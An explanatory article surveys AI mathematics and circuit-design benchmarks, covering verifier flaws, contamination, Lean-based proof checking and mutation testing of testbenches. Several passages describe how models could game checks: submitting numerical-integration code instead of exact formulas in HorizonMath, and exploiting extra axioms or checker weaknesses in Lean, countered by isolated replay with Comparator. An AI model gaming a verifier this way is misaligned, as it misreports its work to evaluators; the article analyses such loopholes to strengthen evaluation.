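Models had to write a program that builds a hypergraph for any n and beats the old bound by a constant factor, with the improvement already present at n = 15. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Brian confirmed the solution. He had wondered whether its approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

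Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never did. Four runs are too few to conclude that the last three couldn't solve it, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, would fail all four runs with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

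### Removed and relabelled problems

Epoch AI keeps a public log of changes to the benchmark. The main ones up to mid-September 2026 were:

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Removed one problem | No solution would be publishable in its own right |
| 31 July | Removed two problems, on surfaces with many singularities and on knots | The verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough |
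| 31 July | Removed the hypergraph problem | Not notable enough |
| 11 August | Marked a problem on the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans | Unclear whether AI supplied the core ideas |
| 12 August | Marked the order-668 problem as solved by AI, provisionally | The announcement credited three people and Claude |
| 16 September | Removed a problem on Littlewood-Richardson coefficients | A counterexample might be too large for the verifier |
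| 16 September | Added the label "human + AI" | People had solved several problems by actively directing AI |

The two faulty verifiers removed in July are the most serious entries for anyone relying on this kind of scoring. The knot problem, which Epoch AI had used in January as its example of a breakthrough, required an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot. Over the following six months, its verifier could have rejected a model's correct solution.

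Such false rejections are hard to notice on open problems because people expect models to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, OpenAI had reason to suspect the tests when capable models kept failing the same tasks. Mathematicians also examine only the outputs that a verifier accepts, so they can catch a false acceptance but will probably never see a false rejection. An earlier sign of trouble with the surface problem came in June, when Epoch AI changed the prompt because the verifier could not handle one of the methods described in it.

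The removals for lack of notability also cast doubt on Epoch AI's description of the benchmark as essentially a preregistration of how interesting its problems are. Epoch AI meant that nobody could play down a problem after AI had solved it. But it removed the hypergraph problem as too minor four months after the problem was solved, and the problem removed in March also had an AI-generated solution. Epoch AI says that the hypergraph decision did not depend on the content of the AI's solution. That is plausible, because the conjecture came from a 2019 paper and so failed the ten-year rule, but applying the rule before anyone had solved the problem would have been more convincing.

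### Who solved it?

A verifier checks a construction but not how it was produced. If people were also involved in finding a solution, its acceptance is therefore hard to use as evidence about AI.

The M₂₃ problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries. A team found one with the help of AI, but one of its members said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Epoch AI counted the solution as human, because at the time it counted a solution as AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. Under the September policy, "human + AI" covers cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. A collaboration like the one on M₂₃ could therefore move from the human total to the AI total without any new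 evidence.

The order-668 label is also open to revision. Nechita guesses that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and an automated loop that kept improving candidates. In January, Epoch AI had warned that a company running a well-designed search on a supercomputer for a month might solve a problem with less mathematical insight than the problem seemed to need. The matrix settles the mathematical question, but it is weak evidence of what Claude can do alone until the team publishes its method.

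An unsolved problem may also be easier than it looks because someone has already published most of the solution. The model could have learned that work in training, even if the final answer was not in its training data. This would be close to what Angulo and colleagues call derivative contamination. However, mathematicians also build on earlier papers, so Epoch AI objects only if an existing result already contained most of the solution and the people who tried the problem had missed it.

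### HorizonMath

HorizonMath has more problems than Epoch AI's benchmark, and its verifiers are public. AI agents searched the research literature for candidates, and human experts narrowed the list to 113 problems (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*). Ten already have solutions and serve as a calibration set, and the other 103 are unsolved.

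The benchmark uses three kinds of check:

- **Existence.** The model must produce an object that nobody has found, and the verifier tests every required property. One task asks for three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10-by-10 grids with each digit once in every row and column. When any two of the grids are laid over each other, all 100 ordered pairs of digits must appear.
- **Improvement.** The model must beat a published record. The verifier measures the new object and accepts it only if it is strictly better.
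- **Closed form.** The model must find an exact formula for a number that researchers can calculate only approximately. The verifier compares the formula's value with a reference value to min(20, D) digits, where D is the number of reliable digits in the reference.

In one closed-form task, the number is an integral from physics, I₀ ≈ 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found

I₀ = Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

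where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and the paper also gives a derivation.

Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula even without a derivation. If a search tried 10¹² unrelated formulas, each with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of matching by accident, the chance of any false match would be about 10⁻⁸. If the reference had only eight reliable digits, the same search would produce about 10,000 false matches, so the strength of this check depends heavily on the number of reliable digits.

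Wang and colleagues tested nine model setups, generally with one attempt per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved the most problems, 13 (11.5%), but seven of these were in the calibration set. It solved 6 of the 103 unsolved problems (5.8%). GPT-5.4 Pro had already found three of those six solutions, so those three are weaker evidence about the later model if its training data included them.

The six new results are the formula for I₀, three other formulas, a better constant in an upper bound from graph theory, and a better arrangement of 128 thin triangles. The triangles have fixed slopes, and the aim is to slide them so that together they cover as little area as possible. The previous best arrangement, found by Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve, covered an area of 0.11481, and GPT-5.4 Pro reduced this to 0.10915. Experts verified all six results.

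The triangle result is an improvement, but GPT-5.4 Pro obtained it by writing a program that makes small changes to the triangles and keeps those that reduce the area. HorizonMath's design rules call for problems that resist standard numerical optimization, which this one evidently did not. The verifier measures area, so a construction found by a search program scores the same as one of equal area based on a new geometric idea.

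### The language model in HorizonMath's pipeline

In the closed-form tasks, a model can match the reference value without finding a closed form, by submitting code that calculates the integral numerically. The values match because the reference was computed in much the same way. HorizonMath therefore forbids numerical integration, infinite series, hard-coded approximations and several other methods, and uses an LLM to check each submission for them.

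This screening has a large effect on the scores. The table shows how many submissions passed both checks, how many passed the numerical check but failed the screen, and the total that the numerical check alone would have accepted.

| Model | Passed both | Failed the screen | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 51 |
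| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Without the screen, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have scored 53% instead of 9%, and the order of the top three would have changed. The ranking therefore depends on a language model's judgement as well as on the deterministic verifiers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screen may sometimes miss a loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate solution, but they give no error rate. If it missed one shortcut in twenty, it would have let through two or three from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which is a lot compared with its score of ten.

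An ordinary program could replace part of the screen, for instance by rejecting any code that calls an integration routine. Hard-coded numbers are harder to detect because the rules allow fractions and every finite decimal is a fraction, so a 20-digit approximation of I₀ looks like a permitted formula. Limiting the length of formulas would catch most such cases, but it could also reject a correct formula that is long.

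The existence and improvement checks are less exposed to this problem because a valid set of Latin squares is a solution however the model found it. A number that matches I₀ counts as a solution only if it comes from an exact formula.

### When acceptance is not proof

A Hadamard matrix that passes the check settles its problem, but an algorithm that quickly factors a few selected integers might still fail on others. Epoch AI accepts this partial evidence to allow many more problems into the benchmark. It tries to set each verifier so that any solution that passes is almost certain to be interesting, and a mathematician then reviews the solution.

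That review worked for the hypergraph problem, for which GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote a general argument. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* has since formalized the result so that a proof checker can verify it. But Epoch AI did not check whether the other models that passed could prove the general result, so their successes show only that their programs passed the verifier's tests. Editorial board member Daniel Litt warns in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that some verifiers may measure something weaker than the problem requires or have a flaw that a model can exploit, and he considers human review essential.

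### Tasks that may have no solution

The checks can also confirm that a construction exists but not that it is impossible. Finding one matrix of order 668 settled the question for that order, but no number of rejected matrices could have ruled one out. A model that correctly proved a task impossible would have nothing to submit, much like o1-preview when it recognised impossible Blocksworld tasks. Epoch AI leaves claims of impossibility to mathematicians and updates the benchmark once they accept a proof.

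Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems (5 to 20 in a set of 50) have no solution that its verifiers could accept, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large to check. A quick computer search would have identified Apple's impossible River Crossing puzzles, but no similar test is available for problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Epoch AI excludes problems that mathematicians broadly agree have no solution, so it would not ask for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

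Its main reply is that a success is meaningful regardless of the other problems, and that failure on every problem at a given level probably is too. The second point is fairly sound. Even if 40% of problems were impossible, the chance that ten independent ones all were would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But the share could be much higher among the hardest problems, and nobody knows the highest achievable score, so, as Litt puts it, "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

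### A bias towards constructions

Most mathematical research does not produce an object that a short program can check. Epoch AI's problems come disproportionately from combinatorics and number theory, and solving them requires an example or algorithm rather than a proof that something holds in every case. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and that AI may be unusually good at such problems. If so, progress on the benchmark would overstate AI's progress in mathematics as a whole.

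In his July 2026 commentary for the launch, board member Dan Romik expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects, but results from October suggest otherwise. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had released on open problems and found that only 78 (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements, so a benchmark restricted to constructions would miss much of what AI can now do in mathematics. These counts don't show whether constructions are easier for AI, because that would require success rates for each kind of problem among the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI's model tried.

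Epoch AI chose not to require proofs in Lean, partly to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs. Thomas Bloom, the third board member, regards the two kinds of benchmark as complementary.

### Access to the verifiers

HorizonMath's verifiers are public, while Epoch AI sells access to its own. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Wang and colleagues criticise this because outsiders can't reproduce the results without paying. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Anyone can write a verifier for Hadamard matrices in a few minutes, but few outsiders could have noticed the fault in the knot verifier.

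Epoch AI gives each model four runs per problem, but a company that buys a copy of the verifier can test thousands of candidates and use the results to guide its search. If the verifier is sound, any solution it accepts is still real and benefits mathematics. However, the company's model will have had far more attempts than a rival's, and a long search is also more likely to hit on any flaw in the verifier.

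Epoch AI replies that it offers access to everyone on the same terms and uses the money to pay the mathematicians who write the problems. It also owns this benchmark outright, whereas OpenAI funded the older FrontierMath Tiers 1-4. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1-3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A verifier for an unsolved problem is less of a risk because it contains no solution to leak. However, buyers must report only their successes to Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and Epoch AI stopped displaying models' failed attempts on its website in June 2026. This makes it harder for outsiders to work out how often AI fails on these problems, which the benchmark was partly meant to show.

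## Open conjectures checked by the Lean proof assistant

The verifiers in HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems can test a matrix or a hypergraph, but most open problems ask for a proof that something holds in every case. A program can check such proofs if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks that use this method on open conjectures. On OEIS Open, from August 2026, the best models solved 30% to 44% of a set of mostly obscure conjectures about whole numbers. On FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, the best model solved 3% of a much harder set, and four others solved none.

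### What the kernel checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its main library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems to build on. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

`theorem mp (P Q : Prop) (hp : P) (hpq : P → Q) : Q := hpq hp`

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes two propositions, P and Q, and assumes a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hpq` that P implies Q. The conclusion is Q. For instance, P could be "n is divisible by 4" and Q could be "n is even".

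The proof is `hpq hp`. Lean treats a proof that P implies Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying `hpq` to `hp` gives a proof of Q. Lean would reject `hp hpq`, because `hp` is not a function.

Lean accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs written out in full detail. People and models usually write tactics, which are commands that work out the detailed steps. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic does not make the system unsound.

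Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic instead of comparing the proof with a stored one, so it can accept a new proof that uses an unexpected method. It can also accept a proof that the conjecture is false. A false conjecture is therefore still a fair task, whereas a model asked for a matrix that doesn't exist has no correct answer to submit. A conjecture is an unfair task only if it can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

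Checking a proof in Lean can catch mistakes that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a number theory proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, turned into Lean. The human authors noticed only afterwards that one step of the draft was wrong, because a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not. Aristotle had replaced it with one that did, and the authors had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to understand the correction.

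### What a secure check requires

A model that is trying to get a proof accepted may find a weakness in the checking instead of a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases it recommends Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. The evaluator supplies the statement, the model supplies the proof, and, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*, an accepted proof meets three conditions:

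1. It proves the identical statement, with the same underlying definitions.
2. It uses only permitted axioms. An axiom is something Lean accepts without proof, so an extra one could simply assume the conjecture. The benchmarks allow Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The kernel accepts it when Comparator replays the whole proof from the beginning.

The replay also has to happen somewhere the model can't reach. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model works in an isolated environment without network access. Only the text of its proof moves to a second environment, where Comparator runs on a clean copy of Lean.

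Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. But these are the same for every problem, while Epoch AI's construction benchmark needs a new verifier for each one. Comparator can also run a second, independent kernel called nanoda, in which case a false proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes another kernel, written in Lean itself, that can check all of Mathlib.

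Looser checks have failed in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had never passed the ordinary kernel check. Because of a bug, since fixed, the software around the kernel had reported them as successful.

### OEIS Open

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of number sequences, and many of its entries include conjectures. Google DeepMind collected 2,649 open conjectures and had its model Gemini pick 500 that looked interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then wrote these 500 in Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned 492 of them into a benchmark. A model gets a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software, and must prove or disprove each conjecture.

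With one attempt and a $50 budget per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 budget each, scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5.

The rise from 30% to 44% reflects both a larger budget and a newer model. Adamczewski found that solve rates grew by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so quadrupling the budget should add about six points. The rest would come from the newer model and from chance, since the standard error on 100 conjectures is about five points. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference.

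Google DeepMind had already tried the same 492 conjectures with AlphaProof Nexus, in which many agents improve a shared pool of partial proofs, and solved 44 (9%). Adamczewski takes this as a sign that a capable model with simple tools may do better than an elaborate search procedure. That may be right, but AlphaProof Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has run the same model in both setups, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the procedure and how much to the model.

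AlphaProof Nexus and Claude Opus 4.8 each cost about $10 per solved conjecture, but Claude's figure excludes its 345 failed attempts. If each of those used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution.

Mathematicians had not struggled with most of these problems. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific contributor, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% of them concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. A 30% score is good evidence that models can settle minor open questions on their own, but weak evidence that they can settle famous ones.

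### Why 147 became 144

Adamczewski graded the submissions with SafeVerify, an older checker with the same purpose as Comparator. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the checker compares each submission with a target file, replays it through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. When he rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, the total fell from 147 (30%) to 144 (29%).

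The small difference hides seven changed verdicts. Comparator didn't confirm the solutions to five conjectures, all of which had an unusual defect in their Lean statements. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources:

147 − 5 + 2 = 144.

Both proofs that SafeVerify rejected were valid. A verifier that stops every program after a minute makes the same kind of error when it rejects a correct program that needs longer to run. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

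### FrontierMath Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to their fields, while others attracted hardly any attention. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

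Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic) solved none.

One of Astra's solutions disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the parts are close enough to needing two, three colours always suffice. The other solution, to problem 126, was a proof about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set.

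The 3% score reflects a cost correction. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the test setup used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's actual rates. As a result, its runs could cost well over $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405.

Epoch AI also gave Astra many further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, it solved five conjectures:

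| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is the oldest of these. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different total. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, but its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

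Astra's 3% success rate and its total of five solved problems shouldn't be combined. The 3% is the success rate for one attempt at a fixed price, under the same conditions for all five models. The total shows what Astra can solve when given more paid attempts, which no other model got. Reporting it as 5 of 68, or 7%, beside the other models' zeros would compare several attempts with one. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while the total cost was more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem.

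Astra's lead on problems 74 and 126 is probably real. It solved them in all ten of its attempts, and the other four models failed on both. The extra attempts help in interpreting the score because two successes out of 68 could easily be luck.

### Seventeen solved by late October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's set, according to its benchmark page. Many of those solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI released its papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased model and says a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

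Within three months, 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list had been resolved, so a 3% score from early September is a poor guide to what the best models could do by the autumn. But that fraction is not a benchmark score, because it combines everyone's efforts and OpenAI has not published how many attempts its model made at each one.

### Wrongly formalised statements

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the Lean statement. It cannot tell whether that statement matches the mathematician's question. Subtraction is a common trap, because Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose a task states that for all natural numbers a and b,

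a − b + b = a.

The identity (a − b) + b = a holds in ordinary arithmetic but fails for Lean's natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2.

If a benchmark accepts only proofs, no model can solve this task, because its statement is false. If the benchmark also accepts disproofs, as Epoch AI's benchmarks do, a model can score by submitting 2 and 3 as a counterexample. Accepting disproofs makes false conjectures solvable, but it also makes a badly written statement more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

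Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. The counts include several versions of the same benchmark, so they don't give an error rate. One linear algebra exercise had lost the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. A combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions, which made the theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

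Research problems are harder to state than exercises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 incorrect statements. At least 83% of the errors arose in translating a clear, accurate statement into Lean. Sometimes the original statement was flawed. For example, attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

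Human reviewers check the collection for mistakes, and more than 2,000 small test statements check whether its definitions behave as expected. Google DeepMind also runs its prover AlphaProof on the collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. People who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements rather than new mathematics, so an unexpectedly easy solution to an open problem is a good reason to check whether the problem was stated correctly.

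Of the Lean statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 come from this collection. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain and that Epoch was still looking for more expert reviewers. OEIS Open has had less review. Google DeepMind had people check the 44 conjectures its system solved, and they found no errors. Adamczewski used the full set without checking it further and expects some statements to be wrong. However, conjectures about whole numbers are relatively easy to state correctly, and he argues that faulty ones should not favour one model much over another.

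Reading a statement is far less work than reading a proof. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it. Of the results in the whole release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after it came out, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

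It also helps if somebody writes the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, its Lean proof used the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes. OpenAI therefore could not adjust the statement to suit its proof.

### Two skills in one score

A model can find a correct argument and still fail because it can't write the argument in Lean. The extra work can be enormous. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib didn't contain.

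*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured this second skill largely on its own. Each of its 341 tasks comes from advanced teaching material and includes the informal proof, so the model mainly has to translate that proof and build whatever Mathlib lacks. With a budget of up to $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra completed 281 (82%). In those solutions, 94% of the proof code was supporting material rather than the proof of the stated result.

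Astra completed 66 tasks that all eight other models failed. Two of those eight, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. Some of Astra's lead there may therefore come from being better at Lean, and the other models may have produced useful ideas that they couldn't formalise within the budget. It may be possible to tell whether they did from transcripts of the failed attempts, but not from the Lean score alone.

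Formalising also depends heavily on being able to test and revise code. On the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 163 when it could run Lean and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer in one go. A Lean benchmark that doesn't let models test their proofs would mostly measure how well they write code without feedback.

### After the proofs are published

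Now that 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures have been solved, later models may learn those proofs in training. Among the models Epoch AI had tested as of 29 October, the latest published knowledge cutoff was June 2026, before the first solution, so the existing scores were unaffected.

For later models, Epoch AI proposes dropping every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This simple method requires an accurate cutoff date but no access to the training data. However, it removes the problems that turned out to be easiest. If a new model's training data ended in November 2026, the comparison would lose all 17 solved conjectures, including the two that account for Astra's score. Astra would then score zero on the remaining 51, the same as the four models it beat.

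The filter can't remove the ideas in a published proof, and those ideas may help a model solve related problems. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Bloom thinks it unlikely that one insight would solve all seven, but a proof of one could well make another easier. Failures will still be informative, because contamination can't explain why a later model fails to prove a conjecture whose proof has been public for months.

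A problem can also be contaminated while it is still listed as open, because whoever keeps the list may not know of an existing solution. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Bloom's choices are less exposed to this because mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades, so a forgotten solution would be surprising.

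### New ideas and old ones recombined

Even when a conjecture has no existing solution, parts of one may already exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, a model repeats a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. The Lean kernel accepts valid proofs of both kinds.

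Experts find it hard to place a proof on this scale. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the solution to the distance problem used existing tools, apparently for the first time in that area. It isn't obvious whether that counts as a new idea. Many respected human papers also apply known tools to a new area, and a small, overlooked change to a known method can solve a famous problem.

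Comparing several proofs of the same result might help show whether a model is reciting a known proof, since it would then probably give the same argument each time. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of problem 126, while its two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. The variety makes simple recall less likely for problems 74 and 126, but it doesn't show that any of the arguments contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom expect a proper judgement to take time.

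Lean also can't assess a result's importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, as for Epoch AI's construction benchmark, people make that judgement in advance, when they choose the problems. Bloom's choice is openly personal and leans towards his favourite topics. First Proof, a separate project, has experts judge the solutions instead. In its second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions, written in ordinary mathematical language, for novelty and clarity as well as correctness. They could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, but every new model requires another round of refereeing.

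## Circuit designs checked in simulation, and how to test the checker

A proof that Lean accepts covers every case of its statement. Most other verifiers, including the simulators that check circuit designs, try only some cases, so a wrong output passes if it works on those. The standard way to measure how much such a check misses is to plant faults in a correct design and count how many the check fails to detect. In an August 2026 audit of RTLLM, a widely used set of circuit-design tasks, the benchmark's own tests missed 320 of 775 planted faults.

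### How a circuit design is graded

Engineers describe digital circuits in code, often in a language called Verilog, and other software turns the code into logic gates. In Verilog, the core of an adder for 8-bit numbers is one line:

`assign sum = a + b;`

An evaluation of such code takes four steps:

1. The model receives a description in words, with the names and sizes of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and writes the Verilog.
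2. A simulator compiles this code together with a testbench, a program that supplies inputs and contains or computes the outputs a correct circuit would give.
3. The testbench sets the inputs, for instance a = 3 and b = 5, and compares the output with 8. If the circuit has memory, the testbench supplies a sequence of inputs, because the output also depends on earlier ones.
4. The verifier accepts the design if every comparison matches.

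A testbench can try all 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs, but only a small fraction of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of two 32-bit inputs. If a design is wrong on one combination in 1,000, a testbench that tries 100 random combinations will miss the error about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

Two well-known benchmarks work this way. VerilogEval has 156 problems and is based on exercises from a teaching website, and RTLLM has 50 designs. *LiveVerilogEval* (Young, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such benchmarks are easy to memorise. The benchmarks contain few problems and small designs, so a model could memorise all of them. Correct circuit designs also tend to have similar code, whereas programmers can usually write the same function in many ways.

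The second reason makes memorisation hard to detect. Young and colleagues altered existing designs to make 73 new tasks, many of them for circuits with no practical use. On one measure of shared vocabulary, GPT-5's code overlapped with the reference design by 53% on VerilogEval and by 29% on the new tasks. They interpret the gap as a sign that the older benchmarks leaked into training data. But if correct designs tend to look alike, a model could score high on this measure without having seen the reference, and unusual circuits would lower the overlap. The pass rates are inconclusive, since six of nine models did worse on the tasks derived from VerilogEval than on the originals, but six of nine did better on those derived from RTLLM.

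### Planting 100 faults

Mutation testing, which dates from 1978, measures the strength of a set of tests. A program takes a correct design that the testbench accepts, makes many copies, and puts one small fault in each, such as replacing + with −, changing > to ≥, or inverting an output. Inverting the output of an 8-bit adder flips all eight bits, so 3 + 5 gives 247 instead of 8. The testbench then runs on every copy, and the share of copies it rejects is its mutation score.

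Suppose the program makes 100 altered copies of a design. Four don't compile, so the testbench can't be run on them. The testbench rejects 72 of the other 96 and accepts 24, for a score of 72/96, or 75%. An engineer then finds that six of the 24 changes make no difference to the circuit's behaviour. For example, in a counter that never goes above 10, checking for "equal to 10" gives the same result as checking for "at least 10". The testbench was right to accept those six, so its corrected score is 72/90, or 80%.

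The remaining 20% is not the false acceptance rate, because planted faults are small by design, while a model that misunderstands a task may produce a circuit that fails on almost every input. A model can also make subtle mistakes that the program never plants. A mutation score is more useful for comparing testbenches and finding what each one fails to check.

Engineers also measure coverage, the share of a design's code and signals that the tests exercise, but a testbench can exercise a line without checking its result. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write testbenches for 95 circuits and planted ten faults in each. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, reached all the coverage targets on 35 circuits, but its testbenches caught all ten faults on only 25 of those. In one case, a network filter was meant to accept the type code 0x0800. The agent's tests included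 wrong codes, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so they could not expose a filter that ignored that bit.

### The GateTruth audit

In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) applied mutation testing to RTLLM but not to VerilogEval. The only other benchmark he considered was NVIDIA's CVDP, which he could not audit because mutation testing starts from a correct design and NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions to keep them out of training data. Secrecy similarly kept outsiders from checking FrontierMath's faulty answers. NVIDIA could keep its solutions private and still run the test itself and publish the scores.

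Forty-six of RTLLM's 50 designs passed their own testbenches and could be audited. Three of the other four failed, possibly because of the simulator. The fourth, a divider, gave wrong answers on RTLLM's own tests, including for 123 divided by 123.

Across the 46 designs, the testbenches caught 440 of the 775 planted faults (57%) and missed 320, and 15 runs timed out. The median score per design was 74%. Thirteen testbenches caught every fault, but 33 fell below 95%, the minimum that Bhadra set for his own tests. Testbenches for the largest designs did worst, with a median score of 61% in the third of designs with the most faults.

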